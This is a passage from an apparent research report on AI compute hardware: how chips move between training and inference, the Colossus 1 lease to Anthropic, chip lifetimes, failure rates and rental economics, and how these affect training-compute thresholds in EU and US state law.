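Larger companies also have daily peaks, even with customers in many time zones. According to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026), demand for Claude seemed highest when European and American users were both at work. For a time Anthropic counted use between 1pm and 7pm GMT more heavily against subscribers' limits, to move some demand to quieter hours. Companies can also fill those hours with less urgent inference instead of training. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell inference at half price to customers who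 can wait up to a day for the results.

Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus gives more recent evidence of work moving around a large fleet. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", which decides which workloads run on which chips across several cloud companies. The chips include Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says it both trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. The company has not published figures like DeepSeek's, so the share of its chips that change jobs in a day is unknown.

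A server can sometimes start contributing to training with little change to its software. In reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so a server that handles customer requests in the afternoon could generate attempts at night with the same software, while other chips update the weights. The operator would only need to send the server updated weights from time to time.

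### Colossus 1

Colossus 1, which xAI built to develop its Grok models, changed jobs when Anthropic leased it in May 2026. The companies and Bloomberg have given different reasons for the change.

SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists Nvidia H100s, H200s and newer GB200s among the site's more than 220,000 GPUs. Musk's explanation that training had already moved to Colossus 2 is consistent with SpaceX's prospectus, which says in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that Grok 5 was then in training there.

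Bloomberg's *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that SpaceX decided to rent out Colossus 1 after technical problems in using it to develop and run Grok. Besides the slow links to two other campuses and the mix of chips, The Next Web's summary mentions ageing network equipment and some accelerators older than the H100.

These accounts can both be true. A company with a newer and more uniform site would want to train there, and trouble with the older site would be another reason to move. The Next Web's headline, that SpaceX "couldn't make the data centre work for Grok", overstates the problem. xAI had trained Grok 3 at Colossus before releasing it in February 2025, so the site could train a frontier model of that time. The problems in Bloomberg's report concern a larger plan to make three sites work as one.

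The capacity of the links between sites was probably a bigger obstacle than distance. Light takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to travel ten miles through optical fibre, and Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. But a model with a trillion parameters has 2 TB of 16-bit gradients. If a link between two sites carried 1 TB a second, sending them across would take two seconds at every training step. With old network equipment the delay could be much longer.

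#### Price and cancellation

The lease has grown since Anthropic announced it. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's final prospectus in June described access to about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is about $5.30 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek assumed $2 per GPU-hour when it estimated the cost of its H800s in 2025, though many of SpaceX's GPUs are newer.

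Under the June terms, either company could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. In a post quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short commitment "as I thought we might need the compute back at some point".

SpaceX also told the US securities regulator in June that it did not depend on Anthropic as a customer. It wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to argue this, because it would have to make public any contract on which it substantially depended. But other deals suggest that demand was high. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) reported talks on another large lease in July.

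By October, the companies had changed the terms again. According to Anthropic's prospectus, it will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total by some point in 2029. Neither side can now give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so SpaceX could not take back any of the capacity before April 2027.

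Anthropic may be the one to end the SpaceX lease. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and it plans to replace this with long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX lease first, but calls this an assumption. If either company ends the lease, Colossus 1 could have a third job within three years of opening.

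#### Is Anthropic's use limited to inference?

Neither Anthropic nor SpaceXAI has announced a limit on what the chips can be used for. Both said the capacity would serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, which is inference, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) took that as the purpose of the whole site. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) instead describes the capacity as being for both training and inference. SpaceXAI's announcement advertises the cluster for training, fine-tuning, inference and scientific computing. The full contracts are not public, so they could contain a restriction, but the announcements describe what Anthropic planned to do with the chips and don't rule out other uses.

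Even if Colossus 1 only serves users, it can increase the amount of training Anthropic does. Anthropic trains and serves models on its TPUs and Trainium chips, so moving some of the serving to Colossus 1 can free those chips for training. To learn how a new inference site affects training, a regulator would need to see the developer's whole fleet.

### Why mixed chips slow training more

Each step of synchronised training takes as long as its slowest part. In inference, a load balancer can send more requests to faster groups of chips, and a slow group delays only the users it serves.

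The reported mix of chips at Colossus 1 allows a rough estimate of how much speed is lost when one training run uses different kinds of chip. An investor note by YK Research repeats a figure of about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. The H100 and H200 have the same peak 16-bit speed, and each GPU in a GB200 system is about 2.5 times as fast. If a training run gave every chip the same amount of arithmetic, the GB200s would be idle about 60% of the time. But they make up only a small part of the site, so the total loss would be about 12% of its peak speed.

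On these figures, mixing chips makes training less efficient but still worthwhile. The operator could also give the GB200s larger shares of the work, or use them for a different job. Much older chips would waste more time. If a run included some A100s and again gave every chip an equal share, the H100s would wait about two thirds of the time, so the operator would do better to leave the A100s out.

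Failures have a similar effect. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At the same rate per chip, a single run across 220,000 GPUs would stop about every 14 minutes. Unless the software could carry on without the faulty part, the operator would have to replace it and return to the last checkpoint each time. In an inference cluster, a failed chip usually affects only the requests that its own group of chips is handling.

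A large site that is hard to use as one training cluster could still run several smaller training jobs, each on one type of chip. A group of 50,000 H200s would have about three times as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3.

### From cryptocurrency mine to AI data centre

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory, where xAI had the first of the cluster's chips running 122 days after starting work. A cryptocurrency mine can offer a large grid connection already in service, which is scarcer than the floor space and roof a factory provides. A new connection can take years to get.

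Most of the equipment in a Bitcoin mine is of little use for AI. A mining machine works on its own, exchanges very little data and can shut down at any time, losing only the income it would have earned. Mines can therefore do without much of what an AI data centre needs.

| Part of the site | Can an AI data centre keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes | Both uses need a large site near a power supply |
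| Grid connection and substation | Mostly | The power is already available, though the wiring inside the building has to change |
| Building shell | Sometimes | Many mines are simple sheds open to outside air, dust and damp |
| Mining machines | No | Their circuits compute only one hash function |
| Cooling | Rarely | Fans that blow outside air past the machines can't cool the densest AI racks |
| Network | No | AI chips need fast links to each other, and the site needs fast links to users |
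| Backup power | The owner usually has to add it | A power cut would interrupt customers or stop a training run |

Power density, the power that equipment uses in a given space, explains much of the cost. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a rack of four draws up to about 40. Nvidia's GB200 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. The owner has to install pipes, pumps and equipment to release the heat outside, and the floor has to carry heavier racks. These requirements also make it harder to move from one generation of AI chips to the next. A hall built for air-cooled H100s may have enough power for GB200s but no way to cool them.

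The Helios site in west Texas is an example of how much grid power can be unavailable for computing after a conversion. The cryptocurrency mining company Argo Blockchain opened it in 2022 and, short of cash, sold it to the financial company Galaxy Digital that December for $65 million. In March 2025 the AI cloud company CoreWeave agreed to lease the first part of the site after its conversion to AI computing. That phase uses about 200 megawatts of grid power to supply 133 megawatts to computing equipment, and the rest covers cooling, other overheads and reserves.

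Galaxy announced in August 2025 that it had borrowed $1.4 billion to cover 80% of this phase's cost and was putting in $350 million of its own. The $1.75 billion total is about $13 million per megawatt of computing equipment, and 27 times what Galaxy had paid for the entire site. It doesn't include the AI chips, which CoreWeave supplies. Galaxy planned to hand over the space in the first half of 2026, roughly a year after signing the lease.

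So the conversion saved Galaxy little of the construction cost, but it let the company start building early because it didn't have to wait for power. For a regulator, a mine's grid connection is a sign that the site could become an AI data centre. The conversion itself should be easy to notice, because it takes months of building work and large deliveries of cooling equipment and chips. Switching from inference to training, by contrast, leaves the outside of the building unchanged.

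### Idle data centres in China

A building designed for AI can also end up in the wrong place or with the wrong equipment. Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* in March 2025 that Chinese companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. At least 150 were operating by the end of 2024. Chen cited reports by the Chinese news outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a high of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

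Many of these projects had counted on demand for training. Builders chose inland regions with cheap land and electricity, because distance from users matters little for training. Then fewer Chinese companies tried to train large models from scratch, especially after DeepSeek released its models for anyone to download. More wanted to run or adapt existing models, and they preferred to do this in data centres close to the big cities.

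Distance alone adds little delay to text services. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre and back, while a language model often takes several hundred milliseconds to produce its first word. A slow or congested network would add more delay. Distance matters more for voice conversations, or for software that sends many short requests one after another. Overnight jobs could run almost anywhere.

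Chen's report also describes problems unrelated to training or inference. Some investors had no experience of running data centres and built poor ones. Others were mainly after government subsidies or cheap land. Changing the workload would not fix a site that never worked well. The 80% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much hardware was stuck because it suited only training.

The Chinese government has since tried to find users for the spare capacity. Reuters reported in July 2025 that officials were planning a national network to pool and sell this capacity, with help from the state telecoms companies. Many sites were then using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, and local governments and companies had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. One difficulty was that the data centres had different chips, some from Nvidia and others from Huawei, which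 need different software, so a customer can't simply spread one job across all of them.

Meanwhile, other Chinese operators were short of chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in November 2025 that the company could not install servers fast enough to meet its cloud customers' orders. Those customers wanted reliable, up-to-date machines with working software, and many of the idle sites could not offer them.

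## What happens to AI chips when newer ones arrive?

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020. Developers have stopped training their largest models on it, but cloud companies still rent it out, and at least one has agreed to do so into 2029. Arguments about how long such a chip lasts are often confused because a chip has at least four lifetimes:

| Lifetime | It ends when | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
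| Frontier-training | Developers stop using the design for the largest models | 2.3 to 4.5 years from the design's release |
| Accounting | The owner has charged the chip's whole cost against profits | 5 to 6 years from purchase at large cloud companies |
| Economic | The chip no longer earns its running costs, or a replacement would earn enough more to justify buying it | More than six years for some A100s |
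| Physical | The chip fails beyond repair | Uncertain, but some chips have run for seven years or more |

### How long a design trains frontier models

Epoch AI measured a chip design's frontier-training lifetime as the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if its training computation was among the ten largest when the developer published it. It left out gaming cards. It also left out any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might use that design again. Among recent designs, 95% of the gaps between one frontier model and the next on the same chip were seven months or shorter.

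Of the chip designs since the V100, which Nvidia released in 2017, five had dropped out of frontier training. Their median lifetime was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5, while seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Before the V100, developers spread their largest training runs over many kinds of chip, and each design trained an average of 2.1 frontier models, compared with 9.3 for the V100 and later designs.

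The sample of five designs is small. Epoch AI also could not identify the chips used to train 24 of 88 frontier models, although it worked out that 15 of those models could not affect the result. Leaving out designs still in use probably makes the median too low, since the longest-lasting designs are the last to enter the sample. The count starts at a design's release, so a company that bought a chip two years later would have less than two years of frontier training left, going by the median.

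A chip that leaves frontier training can still train other models. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with a wider set of notable models and found one design still in use 6.5 years after its release. The median was only 2.1 years, mainly because the wider set included chips that few developers adopted.

### How often chips fail

Estimates of how many data-centre GPUs fail each year range from less than 1% to about 30%. The low figures come from Delta, a computing system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses its records. NCSA replaced four of Delta's 448 A100s in 895 days (0.36% a year) because they would not start, and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days (0.82% a year) because of memory errors.

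The true rates are uncertain because there were so few replacements. Two replacements in 146 days are consistent with any rate between about 0.1% and 3% a year. The chips were also used fairly lightly, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The records cover at most two and a half years, so they can't show whether failures become more common in a chip's sixth or seventh year.

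A much higher figure, 9% a year, comes from misreading the 419 interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training run. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. That makes 220 interruptions among 16,384 chips in 54 days, or 1.3 per hundred chips, which is about nine per hundred over a year.

But Meta was counting interruptions to a job, and a chip that interrupts a job often works fine after a restart. For example, the H100 has spare rows of memory and can use one to replace a faulty row when an operator resets the chip. One chip can also cause several interruptions.

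Chips can have far more errors than failures. In the Delta records, the A100s logged 14,821 serious errors over 895 days, and NCSA replaced four of the chips in that time. The largest group, 8,863 errors, involved the part of the chip that manages access to memory. A user's program, a software bug or the hardware could have caused these errors.

Older chips have shown very different reliability in two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Zeoli reports that in one of them, the laboratory ran 27,756 V100s at more than 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. The total failure rate must have been higher, because this figure covers only one kind of fault.

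The other machine, Titan, had 18,688 GPUs and ran from 2012 to 2019. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to a 2020 study by Ostrouchov and colleagues. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its failure rate of 30% a year on that study. Replacement GPUs installed in 2017 lasted much longer, so a weakness in the original hardware probably explains some of the early failures. Still, Titan shows that a large group of GPUs can wear out within a few years.

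If failure rates stayed constant, about 98% of chips would still work after six years at Delta's A100 rate, 58% at a rate of 9% a year, and 17% at Titan's rate. The Delta figures are the best guide to the A100 and H100 because they count actual replacements of those chips, but nobody has published a comparable count for chips that spent six years in heavy use.

### When cloud companies retire chips

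Cloud companies' retirement dates give some evidence about later years. Google's dates come from Google Cloud's own schedule. Microsoft Azure's 2023 dates come from MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*, and its V100 date comes from Zeoli.

| Nvidia chip | Released | Left Azure | Left Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | August or September 2023 | May 2024 |
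| P100 | 2016 | August or September 2023 | September 2026 |
| V100 | 2017 | September 2025 | No date set by August 2026 |

Cloud providers dropped these chips between seven and ten years after their release. Zeoli gives lower ages for two of them, nine years for the P100 and about seven for the K80, perhaps because he counts from when the providers first offered them. Google plans to withdraw two more old designs, the P4 and T4, in August 2027.

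The P100 lasted three years longer at Google than at Azure. Since both companies had the same model of chip, the difference probably reflects their business decisions more than wear. The end of software support is one reason to retire a working chip. Google Cloud told customers it was withdrawing the K80 after Nvidia announced the end of support for it. Nvidia has also dropped the V100 from version 8.0 of its business AI software, according to its *End of Life Notices*, although version 7 still supports it. An owner who doesn't need new software can keep the chip running.

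Other companies retire chips to make way for better ones. The Taiwanese cloud company TWSC began withdrawing its V100 and T4 services at the end of August 2026 as it moved to newer equipment, according to its *202608 Service Upgrade and Retirement of Selected Old Generation GPU Resource Models*.

A retirement date shows when the last machines left a cloud service. Most of the chips might have left years earlier, and the owner might have scrapped the rest, sold them or kept them for its own work.

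Statements by Google and AWS suggest that AI chips have long working lives. In October 2025 Google's head of infrastructure said that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilised. Zeoli and the software engineer Sean Goedecke both cite this claim, and Goedecke also cites the head of AWS, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last a long time. Google's claim also covers only the chips it still has, which could be fully utilised even if it had already thrown away nine out of ten of its old TPUs.

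The main opposing claim, from an unnamed Google architect quoted in 2024, is that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years in heavy use. Goedecke suspects this was a rough guess, because someone who knew the failure rate of Google's GPUs would probably have given it.

### Why depreciation is a poor guide to a chip's use

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, as a yearly charge called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming a longer life therefore raises reported profits in the early years, even though the chip does the same work.

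By 2023 the largest cloud companies estimated that much of their equipment would have a useful life of about six years, according to theCUBE Research. AWS now uses five years for servers, and Microsoft reports only a range of two to six years. According to the online compilation *GPU Useful Life*, Amazon cut its estimate from six years to five in January 2025, citing faster progress in AI, while Meta, which was buying similar technology at the same time, raised its own from five years to five and a half. Meta's change reduced its reported expenses by $2.9 billion.

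Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 US housing crash, estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) reports that he called stretching depreciation schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated.

Zeoli argues that six years is a reasonable life for a chip, but that spreading its cost equally over those years is misleading because the chip earns most of its money early. His example is an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network. Rented out 70% of the time at market rates, it would pay for itself in less than two years, earning $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and about $12,000 a year by its fourth.

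A later buyer could do much worse. The price of one-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025. At that rate, and with Zeoli's other assumptions, a chip would earn about $8,000 a year after running costs, so recovering the same $40,000 would take five years. Burry's concern was therefore more plausible for chips bought in 2025 than in 2023.

Rajgopal points out that old chips can still work even if the accounts are wrong, and that sensible accounting doesn't make a chip a good investment. Depreciation is also a poor guide to how a chip is being used. A company can move a chip from training to inference in its second year without changing the yearly charge, and can keep using it for years after the charges end.

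### Is there enough work for old chips?

People who worry that AI chips have short lives are usually told about the cascade, in which older chips move to less demanding work. MBI Deep Dives, an investment blog, describes how this could work for an A100 bought in 2021 to train large models. In 2024 the owner moves it to inference for customers who pay extra for fast replies. In 2026 newer chips take over that work, and the A100 moves to cheap bulk inference, where speed matters less. The blog puts the chip's economic life at six to seven years. This model is plausible, but it isn't based on tracking actual chips.

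Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, challenged the idea in December 2025 in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He accepts that old chips will have buyers but doubts that those buyers will pay enough to justify lives of five or six years. He sets three conditions for the cascade to justify them.

Reselling old chips requires enough buyers. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, while the market for used chips was much smaller. Most businesses rent computing power from large clouds and have no use for a second-hand chip. The businesses that could power and cool one are mostly cloud companies, which have their own old chips to sell.

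The cascade also depends on finding other work for each generation of chips before the next one arrives. Nvidia releases new chips about once a year, and each does more work for the same money and electricity. Kshirsagar compares this with Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value in a year. Where power is scarce, an old chip also takes up electricity that a new one could use to earn more.

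Finally, if people still want old chips, rental prices should reflect that demand. Kshirsagar cites hourly prices of $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100 on 17 December 2025, and says both had fallen to little more than the cost of running the chips.

H100 rental prices have risen since then. The table combines Zeoli's figures with Kshirsagar's for December 2025 and figures from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) for October 2026. The figures measure different things, so small differences between rows mean little.

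| Date | H100 rent per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8.00 | Market rate near the peak |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Short-term rentals |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Short-term rentals |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Rental index |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Short-term rentals |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed deals at smaller AI clouds |
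| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |

The price of one-year contracts rose 38% in the five months to March 2026. H100 rents were still rising in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). But renting an H100 still costs only about a third of what it did in 2023.

CoreWeave offers the best-known example of demand for old chips. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, told investors in August 2026 that it had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The full headline describes this as nine years after deployment, counting from the design's release in 2020. But Nvidia made A100s until 2024, according to Goedecke, so some of the chips could be only five years old when the contract ends.

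Intrator also said that the price of older chips was "at or above where it was years ago". But in the general market, H100 rents in September 2026 were well below those of 2024, though CoreWeave's own contracts may have held up better. In late 2025 he said that when a contract for a group of H100s expired, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

Resale prices have been strong too. *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026), an article on the Hungarian hardware news site HardverFokusz.hu, cites data from the market tracker Silicon Data showing that used A100s and H100s were worth more than expected in October 2026, and that B200s, a newer generation, were selling for 158% of their original price. Buyers have more reason to keep using old chips when new ones are this hard to get.

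The evidence from 2026 goes against Kshirsagar's reading of rental prices. Prices did not keep falling, and at least one customer committed to A100s for several more years. His warning about a glut is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what happens when supply catches up with demand, so it can't be tested against prices during a shortage. If AI companies bought fewer chips or earned less from them, old chips would probably lose their customers first.

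### An old A100's rent and costs

A simple calculation shows why a cloud company would keep a six-year-old A100. Zeoli found A100s renting for between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour in September 2026, down from $4.10 when AWS launched them. He puts the running cost at about $0.41 an hour: $0.05 for electricity and $0.36 for space in a data centre. Suppose customers rent the chip 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year, while the owner pays the running cost for all 8,760 hours:

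- At $1.02 an hour, the chip brings in $6,255 a year.
- Running it costs $3,592.
- The owner keeps $2,663. At $1.58 an hour, this rises to $6,097.

The chip's original price doesn't affect whether it's worth running, because the owner can't get that money back by switching it off. Renting it out makes sense at any price above $0.59 an hour. At $1.02, the owner wouldn't lose money even if the chip sat idle 59% of the time.

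These results depend on the running cost. Zeoli's figure leaves out staff, repairs and the cost of finding customers. If the full cost were twice that figure, the owner would lose money at $1.02 and make a profit only above $1.17. Kshirsagar claims that rents had fallen close to the running cost, but doesn't say what that cost was. Using Zeoli's figure, an A100 rented 70% of the time at $1.35 would bring in more than twice what it cost to run.

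An owner with a limited power supply also has to consider whether newer chips would bring in more rent from the same power. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and a B200 up to 1,000, so five A100s can draw as much power as two B200s. The five A100s would rent for $5.10 to $7.90 an hour. The two B200s would rent for about $19 an hour at EconoTimes' late November price of $9.52 each, or 2.4 to 3.7 times as much.

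Kshirsagar is right that an old chip can take up a place that a more profitable one could fill. He puts the new generation at about 25 times the efficiency of older chips, but the difference in profit is much smaller. The owner would also have to find B200s, pay well above their original price and perhaps install new cooling. It may be worth keeping the A100s in an air-cooled hall until new chips become cheaper.

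### Which jobs do old chips do?

Good evidence shows that many chips remain in use for years after they leave frontier training, but there is very little evidence about what they are used for in that time. If a chip design is used to train frontier models for about four years and cloud providers stop offering it after eight, it spends about half of those eight years on other work, which could be inference, fine-tuning, training smaller models or scientific computing. A rental contract like CoreWeave's shows that a customer wants the chips but not how they are used, because the customer can switch them to different jobs from one day to the next.

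Rental prices are weak evidence that customers wanted A100s and H100s mainly for decode, which depends on memory bandwidth. Such customers would pay roughly in proportion to bandwidth. In December 2025 an A100, which has 61% of an H100's bandwidth and 32% of its arithmetic speed, rented for 64% as much. But by autumn 2026 the A100's rent was somewhere between 37% and 58% of the H100's, so the earlier match may have been a coincidence.

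Even an operator with detailed records may not know what its chips are used for. Delta's scheduler recorded the start, end, machines and commands of about 1.4 million jobs, about 74% of which ran on a single GPU. These records did not identify machine learning directly, so Cui and colleagues had to estimate which jobs involved it from the software each job loaded and words such as "model" or "train" in the name its user gave it.

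Commercial companies publish less. Rajgopal had to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data. He chose Meta partly because it had disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals, and he also thought it was easier to study because it did not rent computing power to outsiders. But the lack of rentals makes it harder to see what the chips are used for. An old chip can move from training a language model to choosing advertisements without leaving the company, so there are no rental prices or customers to provide clues.

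Old chips also make up a small share of the total while the industry grows quickly. Zeoli calculates that if the number of chips in use grows by 50% a year and chips last six years, 61% are no more than two years old and only about 12% are more than four years old. The older chips' share of total computing power is even smaller because they are slower. If growth stopped, a third of chips would be more than four years old. A slowdown would make it more important for regulators to know where old chips are, including any sold abroad, and how many lack newer governance features.

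## Do training-compute thresholds still work when hardware changes jobs?

A training-compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, whatever hardware performs them. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is the same size on new chips, on six-year-old A100s, or on servers that handle customer requests by day and train models at night. A developer therefore can't avoid a threshold just by switching hardware. But a regulator checking the developer's figure needs to know how much of the hardware's time went into training.

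### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110, for models | More than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Revoked in January 2025 |
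| US Executive Order 14110, for clusters | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Revoked in January 2025 |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute meets the threshold. The model's provider, usually its developer, then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can also designate models itself. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

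California counts compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)). New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's definition (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). Both states have a separate category for large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. In New York, only these large developers must publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

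A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the European threshold and below both American ones.

### A limit on a run and a limit on a facility

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a threshold for models based on total computation. It also set one for clusters based on computing speed, which applied to cloud companies that hosted large clusters, according to Ansari's paper on hardware-level governance.

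About 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Colossus 1, with its reported mix of chips, has about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A capacity threshold like the order's would have covered the site both when xAI trained Grok there and when Anthropic served Claude from it. Such a threshold applies regardless of how the hardware is used, so it still works when the use changes, but it can't distinguish a site training a frontier model from one answering everyday questions.

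A capacity threshold in FLOP/s still works better for finding some kinds of hardware than others. Reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take about 676,000 H20s, although an H20 can generate text about as fast as an H100 at moderate batch sizes. A very large inference site built from H20s could therefore stay under the limit. The threshold is reasonable for finding places where somebody could train a frontier model, but less so if inference also matters.

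A limit on the total compute used in a training run covers a run that starts in one data centre and finishes in another. A facility limit misses that run if both data centres are small enough to fall below it. But a run limit works only if somebody adds up the compute used at both sites.

### Counting chip-hours

The European Commission offers providers two ways to estimate training computation. One is the familiar 6 × parameters × tokens, which involves no information about hardware. The other starts from the chips:

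- training computation = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The guidelines apply this formula to a small language model whose published description lists 370,000 H100-hours. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, roughly the speed of an H100, together do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP every second. They reach 10²⁶ FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. If they train for only eight hours a night, they need 87 days. The other rows use the same calculation for A100s, which have a peak of 312 TFLOP/s.

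| Hardware | Training time per day | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 24 hours | 2.9 | 29 |
| 100,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 8 hours | 8.7 | 87 |
| 10,000 A100s | 24 hours | 93 | 927 |
| 10,000 A100s | 8 hours | 278 | 2,780 |

In the first two rows, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. The night-time run spreads them over three times as many days but counts the same towards the threshold. A regulator who knew only that the cluster had been switched on for 87 days would calculate that it could have done 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator would need a record of chip-hours by use to find out that training accounted for a third of that.

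The number of chips may also change during a run. Suppose a developer trains on 20,000 of these chips 24 hours a day and adds another 80,000 for eight hours each night. Under the guidelines, providers should apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips, then add the results. Each day has 16 hours with 20,000 chips and eight with 100,000, for a total of 1.12 million chip-hours. At that rate, the run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 62 days.

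Capacity alone is sometimes enough to decide whether a site needs immediate attention. A site with 1,000 A100s would have to train without a break for two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a regulator could leave it for later unless it was working with other sites. DeepSeek's servers released about 9,840 chip-hours a day for research and training. They would take nearly two years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP using only those hours, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip. Capacity is much less useful for judging a large cluster, because the first cluster in the table could cross the European threshold in a few days.

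The result also depends on details that outsiders can't see, such as the number format used in training. An H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its format, so the same chip-hours can represent twice as many FLOP. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% of the reported figure, so a provider could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that took up to 1.17 × 10²⁵.

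The developer has most of this information. A cloud company that rents out the chips may have only the hours, and if a developer splits a run between two cloud companies, each sees only its own part. Ansari notes that the EU, the US order and the UK's voluntary system all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical way to check them. Whether a monitor could provide that check depends on how accurately it can identify what a chip is doing.

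### Inference that counts as training

Some inference is used to train a better model. Servers generate the attempts required for reinforcement learning, and they can also generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model.

The European Commission deals with this by asking what the computation is for. Under its guidelines, providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and an annex gives examples.

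| Computation | Part of the EU total? |
|---|---|
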